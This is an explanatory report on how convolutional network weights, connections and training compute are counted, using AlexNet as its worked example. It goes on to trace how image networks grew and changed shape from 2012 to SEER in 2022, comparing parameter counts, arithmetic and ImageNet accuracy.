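# The growth of convolutional networks and the fall in their training time since 2012

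## How are the size and training time of a convolutional network measured?

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small set of adjustable numbers at every position of its input, which is usually an image. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were training such networks to read handwritten digits by the late 1980s. The design became standard in image recognition after 2012, when a network now called AlexNet won a yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Since then, the largest convolutional networks have grown from tens of millions of adjustable numbers to billions. The time to train a standard one on ImageNet has fallen from days or weeks to less than a minute.

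The size of a convolutional network can mean how many parameters it stores or how many arithmetic operations it performs on each image. For AlexNet, the second figure is twelve times the first. Training time depends on the hardware as well as the network. AlexNet is a useful example because its designers published enough detail to recompute the main figures by hand.

### Layers, weights and connections

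A neural network is a chain of layers, each containing many units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, then usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. AlexNet's function replaces every negative result with zero. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A connection is one use of a weight to link two units for one input image. Each connection requires one multiplication followed by one addition, together called a multiply-add, which counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP).

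In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and each connection has its own weight, so the number of weights equals the number of connections. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input only from a small window of the previous layer, and all the units in a sheet, called a feature map, share one set of weights. Each shared weight is counted once, but every use of it counts as a separate connection.

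A convolutional network can have far more connections than weights, because many connections share the same weight. The network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) takes an input of 28 by 28 pixels. Each feature map in its first layer has 576 units, arranged 24 by 24. Each unit takes input from a 5 by 5 window, which needs 25 weights plus a constant term called a bias, and all 576 units share those 26 numbers. One map therefore has 26 weights and 14,976 connections. If every unit were connected to all 784 pixels with its own weights, the same map would need about 452,000 weights.

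The shared set of weights is a filter, or kernel, and one can picture it sliding over the image. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and a filter needs a separate slice of weights for each. Every filter produces one feature map, so the number of filters in one layer fixes the number of input channels in the next. Two rules follow:

weights in a layer = kernel height × kernel width × input channels × filters

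connections in a layer = output units × weights feeding each unit

The same rules apply to fully connected layers. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze et al., 2017) points out that a fully connected layer is a convolution whose filter is as large as its input, so the filter has only one position and its weights are not shared between positions. The number of output units also depends on stride and pooling. The stride is the distance the filter moves between positions, and a larger stride gives a smaller map. Pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small window. In AlexNet, the pooling layers have no weights.

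Le Cun and colleagues reported both counts for their 1989 network, which had 2,578 independent parameters and 98,442 connections. LeNet-5, the same group's best-known later digit reader, has about 60,000 weights and needs 341,000 multiply-adds per image by Sze and colleagues' count. In 1998, its designers counted 345,308 connections, including biases and pooling layers. According to a table in *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016), the convolutional layers hold 2,600 of the 60,000 weights but account for 283,000 of the 341,000 multiply-adds.

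### AlexNet, layer by layer

AlexNet has the same broad plan as LeNet-5 but is much larger. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last with 1,000 units, one for each class of object in the contest. The kernel sizes and unit counts below come from that paper. The weight and connection counts follow from the two rules and leave out about 10,600 biases.

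| Layer | Kernel (height × width × input channels) | Filters | Weights | Output units | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 96 | 34,848 | 290,400 | 105.4 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 256 | 307,200 | 186,624 | 223.9 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 384 | 884,736 | 64,896 | 149.5 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 384 | 663,552 | 64,896 | 112.1 million |
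| Convolutional 5 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 256 | 442,368 | 43,264 | 74.8 million |
| Fully connected 1 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 4,096 | 37,748,736 | 4,096 | 37.7 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 1 × 1 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Fully connected 3 | 1 × 1 × 4,096 | 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 1,000 | 4.1 million |
| Total | | | 60,954,656 | 659,272 | 724.4 million |

The layer in the second row has 256 filters with 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights each, or 307,200 weights in total. Each filter is applied at 27 × 27 positions, which gives 186,624 units across the layer. Each unit uses 1,200 weights, so the layer has 223.9 million connections. It holds half a percent of the network's weights and does 31% of its arithmetic, while the first fully connected layer holds 62% of the weights and does 5% of the arithmetic.

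AlexNet's convolutional layers hold 3.8% of its weights and 92% of its connections. Sze and colleagues also count 61 million weights and 724 million connections in the whole network, and the survey *Accelerating CNN inference on FPGAs* (2018) gives the same split between convolutional and fully connected layers. AlexNet has about 1,000 times as many weights as LeNet-5 and 2,100 times as many connections.

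The published descriptions contain a few errors that can affect a recount. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give the input as 224 by 224 pixels, but an 11 by 11 filter moving four pixels at a time does not fit that width a whole number of times. An input of 227 by 227, the size Sze and colleagues use, gives exactly 55 positions a side, and therefore the 290,400 units in the table (55 × 55 × 96). Stanford course slides (2021) give an older figure of 253,440 units for this layer. That cannot be right for square maps, because dividing it by 96 gives 2,640 positions, which is not a square number. The effect on the total is only 2%.

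A larger discrepancy comes from the hardware. AlexNet was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one chip, so its designers split the filters equally between two chips. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, a filter takes input only from maps on its own chip, so filters in the second layer have 48 input channels although the first layer has 96 filters. Counting as if every filter took input from all the maps in the previous layer gives about 1,135 million connections, 57% too many. Iandola's thesis *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) lists 7.0 trillion FLOP for training AlexNet on a batch of 1,024 images, which matches the version without the split. Anyone comparing AlexNet with later networks should check which version a source has counted.

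### ImageNet

Training time depends on the number of images as well as the size of the network. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full ImageNet collection has 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories. In most writing about training times, and in the rest of this report, "ImageNet" means the much smaller set that the yearly contest used from 2012, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images. Many of the classes are narrow, including 120 breeds of dog.

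The organisers gathered candidate pictures by querying several image search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. The classes have not changed since 2012, so one pass through ImageNet covers the same pictures in studies years apart, though not necessarily at the same resolution.

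Researchers score a network by its top-1 error, the share of test images for which its highest-ranked label is wrong, or by its top-5 error, the share for which the correct label is not among its five highest-ranked. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%. The entry that won the 2012 contest averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, and had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The amounts of computation worked out below are for one network, and the winning entry needed several times as much.

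### From connections to training compute

Training starts from random weights and repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the computer runs a group of images, called a batch, through the network and compares the resulting probabilities with the correct labels. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each weight. A gradient update then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the average error over the batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. AlexNet used batches of 128 images, so each epoch took about 9,400 updates, and it trained for roughly 90 epochs, or about 840,000 updates.

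Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations in all of this:

training compute = 3 × 2 × connections × images × epochs

The 2 converts multiply-adds into FLOP. The 3 covers one forward pass and a backward pass that takes twice as much arithmetic. The appendix to *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning* (2024) explains why for a convolutional layer. The forward pass is one convolution. The backward pass needs two, one for the gradient of the layer's weights and one for the gradient of its inputs, which the previous layer uses to continue the calculation. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The rule was still in use in 2026, when *OCCAM*, a paper on networks that model biological cells, estimated training compute with it.

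AlexNet's training compute is 3 × 2 × 724.4 million × 1.2 million × 90 = 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) measures the compute of later image classifiers against this figure.

The estimate is probably good to within 10%, far closer than any comparison over a decade of growth requires. The first layer has no layer before it, so training doesn't require the gradient for its inputs, and its backward pass takes only as much computation as its forward pass. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, points this out in its study of the ratio. The first layer has 15% of AlexNet's connections, so the correction takes about 5% off the total. Using the 2012 contest's exact image count instead of the rounded 1.2 million adds 7%. Updating the weights adds less than a tenth of a percent, because it happens only once per batch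 of 128 images. The formula also ignores the computation for pooling and the non-linear functions.

Training compute depends on the number of epochs as much as on the number of connections. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used dropout to keep their network from fitting its training images too closely. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in two of the fully connected layers at each step. It roughly doubled the number of updates the network needed, and so the compute, without adding any weights.

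### From compute to training time

Training time is the elapsed time from the start of training to its end, or to the point where the network reaches a set accuracy. It follows from the compute and the hardware:

training time = training compute / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A chip's peak speed is the largest number of floating-point operations it can perform per second (FLOP/s). Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful arithmetic. Most of the rest is lost while the chip waits for data from its own memory or from other chips.

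AlexNet trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s. These were graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built to draw video game scenes that are also good at performing many multiply-adds at once. Each had a peak of about 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed the pair would have finished in 41 hours. The middle of the reported range is about 132 hours, which puts utilisation at 31% (34% for five days, 29% for six). Multiplying chips by hours gives 264 chip-hours, a fairer measure of the hardware a run ties up than elapsed time.

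A utilisation of 31% was respectable for code that the designers had to write themselves, though it is at the low end of the 30% to 75% that Epoch AI later measured for most of the networks it tested. The range matters because many papers report only the chips used and the number of days, so historians of the field have to assume a utilisation to estimate the number of operations. Erdil and Besiroglu often assume 30%. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend 40% for networks other than language models, though they are unsure of the best value. For AlexNet, 30% would give 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP and 40% would give 6.0 × 10^17, which is 28% above the direct count. Counting the operations is the better method where a paper gives enough detail to do so.

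The formula also separates the ways to shorten training. Engineers can use faster chips or raise utilisation with better software. They can add chips, which cuts the elapsed time but leaves the number of operations unchanged, as *OCCAM* notes of its own estimates. Researchers can also find a network or training method that reaches the same accuracy with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress here.

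Two basic methods divide the work among chips. AlexNet used model parallelism, in which each chip holds and computes a different part of the network. In data parallelism, each chip holds a complete copy of the network, processes different images from the batch, and shares its gradients with the others so that all copies stay identical.

Elapsed time alone is a poor measure of the scale of a training run. The 1989 digit reader took about three days to train on a Sun workstation, with 30 passes through 9,840 images. That is about 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP by the compute formula, though the true figure is somewhat higher because Le Cun and colleagues used a more elaborate form of gradient update. AlexNet needed over two million times as much arithmetic but took only about twice as long. Claims like the one made in 2015 that training had fallen from weeks to hours are therefore hard to judge without knowing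 the network, the accuracy and the number of chips.

### What the counts predict

The number of weights determines how much space a network takes up. At the usual four bytes each, AlexNet's 61 million weights fill 244 megabytes. The number of weights also determines how much data chips must exchange under data parallelism, because each chip sends one gradient per weight after every batch. The number of connections determines the amount of arithmetic, and therefore how long it takes on a given chip at a given utilisation.

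*One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) gives the rule of thumb that convolutional layers in networks of that period have about 5% of the parameters and 90–95% of the computation. Removing AlexNet's fully connected layers would cut its storage by 96% but its arithmetic by only 8%. Some later designs shrank or dropped these layers, so a fall in parameter count after 2012 does not necessarily mean that a network needs less computation.

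Weights also account for only part of the memory used during training. The chip has to keep the output of every unit for every image in the batch until the backward pass has used it. For AlexNet (again without the two-chip split) and a batch of 1,024 images, Iandola puts these outputs at 1,680 megabytes and the weights at 249 megabytes.

Neither the number of weights nor the amount of arithmetic measures how well a network recognises images. Iandola compares AlexNet with Network-in-Network, which has no fully connected layers and uses many filters only one pixel wide. Network-in-Network has an eighth of AlexNet's weights, needs nearly the same amount of arithmetic, and is about as accurate. In the same comparison, VGG-19, a larger network from 2014, uses twelve times as much computation as its contemporary GoogLeNet and is about as accurate.

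AlexNet's designers found that removing any one of the middle convolutional layers lowered the network's top-1 performance by about 2%. They also wrote that no convolutional layer held more than 1% of the parameters, which is slightly too low, since the third has 1.5%.

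## How did the networks grow from 2012 to 2015, and why did parameter counts then fall?

In the three years after AlexNet, researchers built convolutional networks with up to 213 million weights, three and a half times AlexNet's count, and up to 19.6 billion multiply-adds per image, 27 times AlexNet's. Yet some of the best networks of 2014 and 2015 had far fewer weights. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest, had only 7 million.

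The table lists the main networks of the period, and its layer counts include only layers with weights. OverFeat came from New York University, VGG from Oxford, GoogLeNet from Google, Deep Image from Baidu and the ResNets from Microsoft.

| Network | Year | Layers | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Top-5 error, ten crops | Top-5 error, best for one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
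| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 61 | 0.72 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| OverFeat fast | 2013 | 8 | 145 | 2.81 | – | 16.3% |
| OverFeat accurate | 2013 | 9 | 144 | 5.37 | 14.7% | 14.2% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 138 | 15.5 | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 19 | 144 | 19.6 | – | 7.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 22 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Deep Image | 2015 | 16 | 212.7 | 15.5 | – | 5.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 2015 | 34 | 21.8 | 3.6 | 7.5% | 5.7% |
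| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 60 | 11.3 | 5.7% | 4.5% |

The table has two error columns because a network's error depends on how it is tested. Testers often cut several overlapping squares, called crops, from each image and average the network's predictions over them. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) report in *Going deeper with convolutions* that a single GoogLeNet has a top-5 error of 10.1% with one crop, 9.2% with ten and 7.9% with 144. The ten-crop column is the fairer comparison. The last column gives each team's best figure, whatever the method.

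Most of the counts come from the networks' designers. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* gives the number of weights in ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. The number of weights in ResNet-34 and the number of multiply-adds in Deep Image follow from the published layer sizes.

### More filters, smaller strides, more layers

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) lists three ways designers had made networks more complex: more layers, more filters in each layer, and smaller strides. These changes affect the numbers of weights and connections differently.

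Doubling the filters in every layer also doubles the input channels of each filter after the first layer, so weights and connections both rise about fourfold. The fast version of the network in *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013) kept AlexNet's eight layers but had 1,024 filters in each of the last two convolutional layers, where AlexNet has 384 and 256. Those two layers have 14.2 million weights and 2.0 billion connections, against 1.1 million and 187 million in AlexNet. AlexNet's figures for these layers are half what they would be if its filters were not split between two chips, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The extra feature maps also increased the weights in the next layer, the first fully connected one, from 38 million to 113 million.

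A smaller stride adds connections without adding weights to the layer. Halving the stride doubles the number of filter positions along each side of the map, so the layer has about four times as many connections. The accurate version of OverFeat moves its first filters two pixels at a time, while the fast version moves them four. Each first-layer map has 108 × 108 = 11,664 units in the accurate version and 3,136 in the fast one. The accurate version has slightly fewer weights but 1.9 times the connections, and its top-5 error is two percentage points lower. Sermanet and colleagues write that a large stride makes the network faster but less accurate. Their two versions also differ in depth and filter size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stride.

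In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested the effect of depth by increasing the number of layers from 11 to 19 while keeping the rest of the VGG design nearly constant. When they trained and tested at a single image size, top-5 error fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, and the gains had levelled off by 19 layers. The number of weights rose by only 8%, from 133 million to 144 million, while the number of multiply-adds rose from 7.6 billion to 19.6 billion.

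### Why VGG used small filters

Almost all of VGG's filters are 3 by 3, much smaller than the 11 by 11 filters in AlexNet's first layer. Stacking small filters covers the same area as one large filter. A unit in the second of two 3 by 3 layers takes input from a 3 by 3 block of units, each of which covers a 3 by 3 window, so together they cover 5 by 5. A third layer extends this to 7 by 7. If every layer has C input channels and C filters, the weights are:

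three 3 × 3 layers: 3 × (3 × 3 × C × C) = 27C²

one 7 × 7 layer: 7 × 7 × C × C = 49C²

The single layer needs 81% more weights than the stack. With 256 channels, the single layer has 3.2 million weights and the stack has 1.8 million. VGG's convolutional layers keep the maps at the same size, so the number of connections differs by the same ratio. The stack also applies the non-linear function three times instead of once, which lets it represent more complicated patterns.

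Simonyan and Zisserman tested the idea on their 13-layer network by replacing each pair of 3 by 3 layers with a single 5 by 5 layer. The shallower network's top-1 error was 7% higher.

VGG was still a large network, because the argument applies only to convolutional layers, which hold 14.7 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights. *Tensor Contraction Layers for Parsimonious Deep Nets* (2017) puts 119.5 million in the two hidden fully connected layers. The first of these takes in 512 maps of 7 by 7 and has 4,096 units, so it needs 7 × 7 × 512 × 4,096 = 102.8 million weights. This layer accounts for 74% of the network's weights and 0.7% of its arithmetic.

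Convolutional layers do most of the arithmetic, and VGG moves its filters one pixel at a time over the full 224 by 224 image. Its second layer has only 36,864 weights but applies them at 50,176 positions, for a total of 1.85 billion connections. That layer alone does two and a half times as much arithmetic as all of AlexNet.

Deep Image has the most weights in the table, and nearly all of the increase over VGG-16 is in the fully connected layers. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes a configuration with the same arrangement of convolutional layers as VGG-16 but 6,144 units in each hidden fully connected layer instead of 4,096. This adds 74 million weights, or 54%, but increases the arithmetic by only about 0.5%.

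Deep Image's best single network had a top-5 error of 5.4%, well below VGG's 7.1%. The difference should not be attributed to the extra weights, because Wu and colleagues trained several configurations, some with even wider layers, and do not say which one gave that result. They also used larger training images and distorted them far more aggressively than earlier teams did. A network they trained on 512-pixel images had an error of 7.4%, compared with 8.0% for one trained on 256-pixel images.

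### How GoogLeNet got by with 7 million weights

GoogLeNet's designers aimed to use no more than 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image, so that the network would be practical to run. They built most of it from repeated units called Inception modules. Each module applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters and a pooling step to the same input in parallel, then passes on all the resulting maps together.

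The larger filters require a lot of computation when the input has many channels, so the module first reduces the number of channels with 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter computes a weighted sum across the channels at a single position. Sixteen of these filters turn any number of input channels into 16.

The first Inception module receives 192 maps of 28 by 28, and its 5 by 5 branch has to produce 32 maps. The weights needed are:

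directly: 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600

with a reduction to 16 channels: (1 × 1 × 192 × 16) + (5 × 5 × 16 × 32) = 3,072 + 12,800 = 15,872

Both versions apply every weight at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so the multiply-adds fall from 120 million to 12 million. A 1 by 1 step also reduces the number of channels before the 3 by 3 filters, but by less. Without any of these 1 by 1 steps, the module would have about 387,000 weights instead of 163,000. It would also output 416 maps instead of 256, because the pooling branch would keep all 192 of its channels, and the next module would then need more computation.

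The reduction could discard useful information. Szegedy and colleagues argue that a short list of numbers can still describe a fairly large patch of an image, and the network's accuracy suggests that little important information was lost. However, they call it questionable whether the network's quality is due to the theory that led them to the design.

GoogLeNet saves even more weights at the end of the network. Its last module produces 1,024 maps, each 7 by 7. Connecting these to three fully connected layers like VGG's would take 226 million weights. GoogLeNet instead averages each map down to one number, an idea from the earlier Network-in-Network design, and connects the resulting 1,024 numbers directly to the 1,000 classes, which takes 1.02 million weights. The three VGG-style layers would have added only about 15% to the arithmetic, so average pooling mostly saves weights, while the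 1 by 1 reductions save both weights and arithmetic.

Accuracy did not suffer. Szegedy and colleagues found that moving from fully connected layers to average pooling improved top-1 accuracy by about 0.6%.

"Going Deeper with Convolutions" states that GoogLeNet has 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet, but the layer sizes it lists give 7.0 million, which is just under nine times fewer. That count excludes two extra classifiers attached to the network's middle layers during training to strengthen the gradient there. These had another 6.4 million weights, according to the published layer sizes, and the designers discarded them after training.

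### How ResNet reached 152 layers

Very deep networks had been hard to train. VGG's designers started training their deeper versions with some layers copied from the trained 11-layer one. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the random starting weights. When these have the usual fixed spread of values, the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the layers. They calculated that in one VGG version with ten convolutional layers, the gradient reaching the second layer would be about 17,000 times smaller than with a spread suited to each layer. Setting the spread layer by layer allowed a 30-layer network to learn.

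Adding layers could still make a network less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one had a higher top-1 error, 28.5% against 27.9%. It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, the 34-layer network could have matched the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the additional ones pass their input through unchanged, but training did not produce that solution, even when the team ran it for three times as long.

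Their remedy was the shortcut connection, which adds a block's input, x, to what the block's layers compute from it, F(x), so that the block outputs F(x) + x. To pass the input through unchanged, the layers now only need to output zero, which they can easily learn by shrinking their weights. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's top-1 error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's hardly changed (27.9%).

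It is less clear why plain networks fail. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* presents shortcuts as a solution to vanishing gradients, but He and colleagues thought that explanation unlikely and left the question open. Their plain networks rescaled the signals after every convolution, and the gradients they measured had not vanished.

A basic shortcut has no weights and needs only additions, so it makes extra layers useful without reducing the arithmetic they need. ResNet-152 needs 42% less arithmetic than VGG-19 because of other parts of the design. ResNets shrink the image early. One convolutional layer and one pooling layer bring it down to 56 by 56, which takes 118 million multiply-adds. VGG-19 uses 4.7 billion in the four convolutional layers before its maps are that small.

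ResNets also have fewer filters at each map size. On 56 by 56 maps, ResNet-34 has 64 filters per layer, compared with 256 in VGG-19. A typical ResNet-34 layer at this size also has a quarter of the input channels, so it needs only 116 million multiply-adds, a sixteenth of the 1.85 billion in VGG-19.

For the versions with 50 or more layers, He and colleagues were concerned about how much training time they could afford, and switched to a "bottleneck" block that uses 1 by 1 filters much as GoogLeNet does. On maps with 256 channels, the block has three layers:

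| Layer in the block | Channels in | Channels out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 256 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 3 × 3 | 64 | 64 | 36,864 |
| 1 × 1 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |
| Total | | | 69,632 |

Two ordinary 3 by 3 layers with 256 input and output channels would have 1.18 million weights, 17 times as many as the bottleneck block. On a 56 by 56 feature map, the bottleneck block uses 218 million multiply-adds. Later blocks use about the same number, because the designers doubled the number of filters each time they halved the height and width of the feature maps. ResNet-152 has 50 of these blocks, which account for nearly all of its 11.3 billion multiply-adds.

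Adding layers did not always reduce error. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes, a ResNet with 1,202 layers had a test error of 7.9%, against 6.4% for one with 110 layers. Both fitted the training images about equally well, and Kaiming He and colleagues blamed overfitting for the difference.

### SqueezeNet

In *SqueezeNet* (2016), Iandola, Han and colleagues tried to match AlexNet's accuracy with as few parameters as possible. Model size was at first the team's only measure, according to *Keynote: Small Neural Nets Are Beautiful* (2017). SqueezeNet has 1,248,424 parameters, about 49 times fewer than AlexNet. Its top-1 accuracy is 57.5%, against 57.2% for the copy of AlexNet they compared it with, and both have a top-5 accuracy of 80.3%.

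SqueezeNet takes GoogLeNet's methods further. It has no fully connected layers and ends in average pooling. Each of its eight modules reduces the input to a few channels with 1 by 1 filters, then expands it with a mixture of 1 by 1 and 3 by 3 filters. The first module reduces 96 channels to 16 and expands them to 128, using 11,776 weights, while a single 3 by 3 layer from 96 channels to 128 would need 110,592.

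The paper's title also gives a model size of under half a megabyte, which combines the savings from SqueezeNet's design with those from compression. At four bytes per weight, the design alone reduces the model to 4.8 megabytes from AlexNet's 240, a 50-fold reduction. Iandola and colleagues then removed about two-thirds of the trained network's weights and stored the rest with six bits each instead of 32, which brought the file down to 0.47 megabytes, 510 times smaller than AlexNet. The same kind of compression shrinks AlexNet itself 35-fold, to 6.9 megabytes, with no loss of accuracy. Because this compression happens after training, it doesn't reduce the compute used in the original training run.

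SqueezeNet also takes more arithmetic than AlexNet. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) gives 833 million multiply-adds per image, 15% above AlexNet's 724 million. SqueezeNet's designers kept the maps large until late in the network because they expected this to improve accuracy, but each filter must then be applied at more positions. Large maps also take up more memory. At a batch size of 128, SqueezeNet occupies 8,225 megabytes on a GPU and AlexNet 2,287, according to *The Ramifications of Making Deep Neural Networks Compact* (2020).

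### What a parameter count says after 2014

On average, AlexNet uses each of its weights 12 times per image. The figure is 37 for the accurate version of OverFeat, 112 for VGG-16, about 190 for ResNet-152, 215 for GoogLeNet and 667 for SqueezeNet. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a network needs. ResNet-152, for example, has almost exactly as many weights as AlexNet but does 16 times as much arithmetic.

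Networks with more weights were also no longer consistently more accurate. With ten crops, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 are within 0.2 percentage points of each other, although VGG-16 has 20 times the weights. ResNet-34 is more accurate than both, with 22 million weights. The number of multiply-adds is a much better guide to how much computation a network needs, but a higher number doesn't always mean better accuracy. VGG-16 does four times as much arithmetic as ResNet-34 and is less accurate.

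Within one family of designs, the ResNets, weights, arithmetic and accuracy still rise together from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, though not in proportion. ResNet-50 has 17% more weights than ResNet-34 and does about 5% more arithmetic.

The change also made the networks easier to train on many chips. Krizhevsky had pointed out in 2014 that data parallelism is efficient when a network does a lot of computation per weight. By that measure, GoogLeNet and the ResNets were much better suited to data parallelism than AlexNet.

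## How large have convolutional networks become since 2016?

Convolutional networks began to grow again in 2018. The largest so far appears to be a version of Meta's image network SEER, with about 10 billion weights. That is 47 times as many as Deep Image, the largest network of 2015, and 164 times as many as AlexNet. Several networks with less than a tenth as many weights as SEER are more accurate on ImageNet.

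Researchers pretrained most of these networks on a much larger set of images than ImageNet. They then fine-tuned each network by replacing its last layer with a new one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and continuing training on ImageNet. The exception is AmoebaNet-B, which was trained on ImageNet alone.

| Network | Year | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (billions) and image width | Images in main training set (millions) | Top-1 accuracy |
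|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 2018 | 829 | 153 at 224 pixels | 940 | 85.4% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 2018 | 557 | – | 1.28 | 84.4% |
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | 2019 | 928 | about 830 at 480 pixels | 300 | 87.5% |
| NFNet-F4+ | 2021 | 527 | 367 at 512 pixels | 300 | 89.2% |
| SEER, first version | 2021 | 1,300–1,500 | about 256 at 224 pixels | 1,000 | 84.2% |
| SEER, largest version | 2022 | 10,000 | about 1,900 at 224 pixels | 1,000 | 85.8% |
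| ConvNeXt-XL | 2022 | 350 | 179 at 384 pixels | 14.2 | 87.8% |
| InternImage-H | 2022 | 1,080 | 1,478 at 640 pixels | 427 | 89.6% |

Papers from this period often use "FLOPs" to mean multiply-adds. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021), for example, lists 4.1 billion FLOPs for ResNet-50, close to the 3.8 billion multiply-adds that the network's designers counted. The figures for BiT and SEER are estimates based on the widths of their layers. The largest SEER has layers 3.83 times as wide as a version with 693 million weights and 128 billion multiply-adds. Multiplying both counts by the square of that ratio, 14.6, gives estimates of 10.1 billion weights and 1.9 trillion multiply-adds.

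### Larger datasets

By 2018, making a network bigger did not always help if it trained only on ImageNet. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) tested this with ResNeXt-101, a 101-layer relative of ResNet. ResNeXt divides the channels in some layers into groups, and each filter takes input only from its own group, much as AlexNet's filters took input only from their own chip. The team enlarged the network by adding channels to each of its 32 groups.

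"Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining" (2018) tested ResNeXt networks of increasing size. When they were trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy levelled off at about 79.6% with 193 million weights. Pretraining on 940 million public Instagram photographs, with about 1,500 hashtags as labels, raised accuracy to 84.2% with 193 million weights, 85.1% with 466 million and 85.4% with 829 million. Larger networks were again more accurate, but the last 363 million weights added only 0.3 percentage points.

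Hashtags are unreliable labels, since people often leave out obvious ones or add irrelevant ones. But when Mahajan and colleagues replaced a tenth of the hashtags with random ones, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and it fell by about two when they replaced a quarter. Hashtags made it possible to train on far more images than anyone could label by hand, which took much more computation. Training the 193-million-weight version on a larger set of 3.5 billion images took 336 GPUs about 22 days, or 177,000 chip-hours, compared with 264 for AlexNet.

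A cleaner test of the effect of data comes from Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*. They made every hidden layer of ResNet-152 four times as wide, which raised the number of weights from 60 million to 928 million, close to the sixteenfold increase one would expect. They then trained the same design on three datasets:

| Pretraining set | Images | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
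| ImageNet contest set | 1.28 million | 81.3% |
| Full ImageNet collection | 14.2 million | 85.4% |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 87.5% |

JFT-300M is a private Google dataset labelled by software, and about 20% of its labels are wrong. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that using more data or a larger network could reduce accuracy unless they did both.

Other networks trained only on ImageNet passed the 79.6% plateau. AmoebaNet-B reached 84.4% in the same year. Its 557 million weights are only one possible reason for the higher accuracy, because it also had a different design and used images 480 pixels wide. By 2021 an NFNet, a later Google design, had reached 86.8% without extra images.

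### Training without labels

Self-supervised training removes the need for labels. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained the first SEER model on a billion random Instagram images with a method called SwAV. SwAV makes several altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and assigns each version to a mixture of 16,000 learned clusters. The network learns to predict the assignment of one version from another. SwAV forces the images to spread evenly across the clusters, because otherwise the network could succeed trivially by putting every image in the same one.

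Training took eight days on 512 GPUs, or about 98,000 chip-hours. The number of weights is less certain. The paper's abstract gives 1.3 billion, its main text gives 695.5 million, and a later paper from the same group gives 1.5 billion. The 695.5 million figure is almost certainly a mistake, because the layer widths printed beside it belong to the next smaller version.

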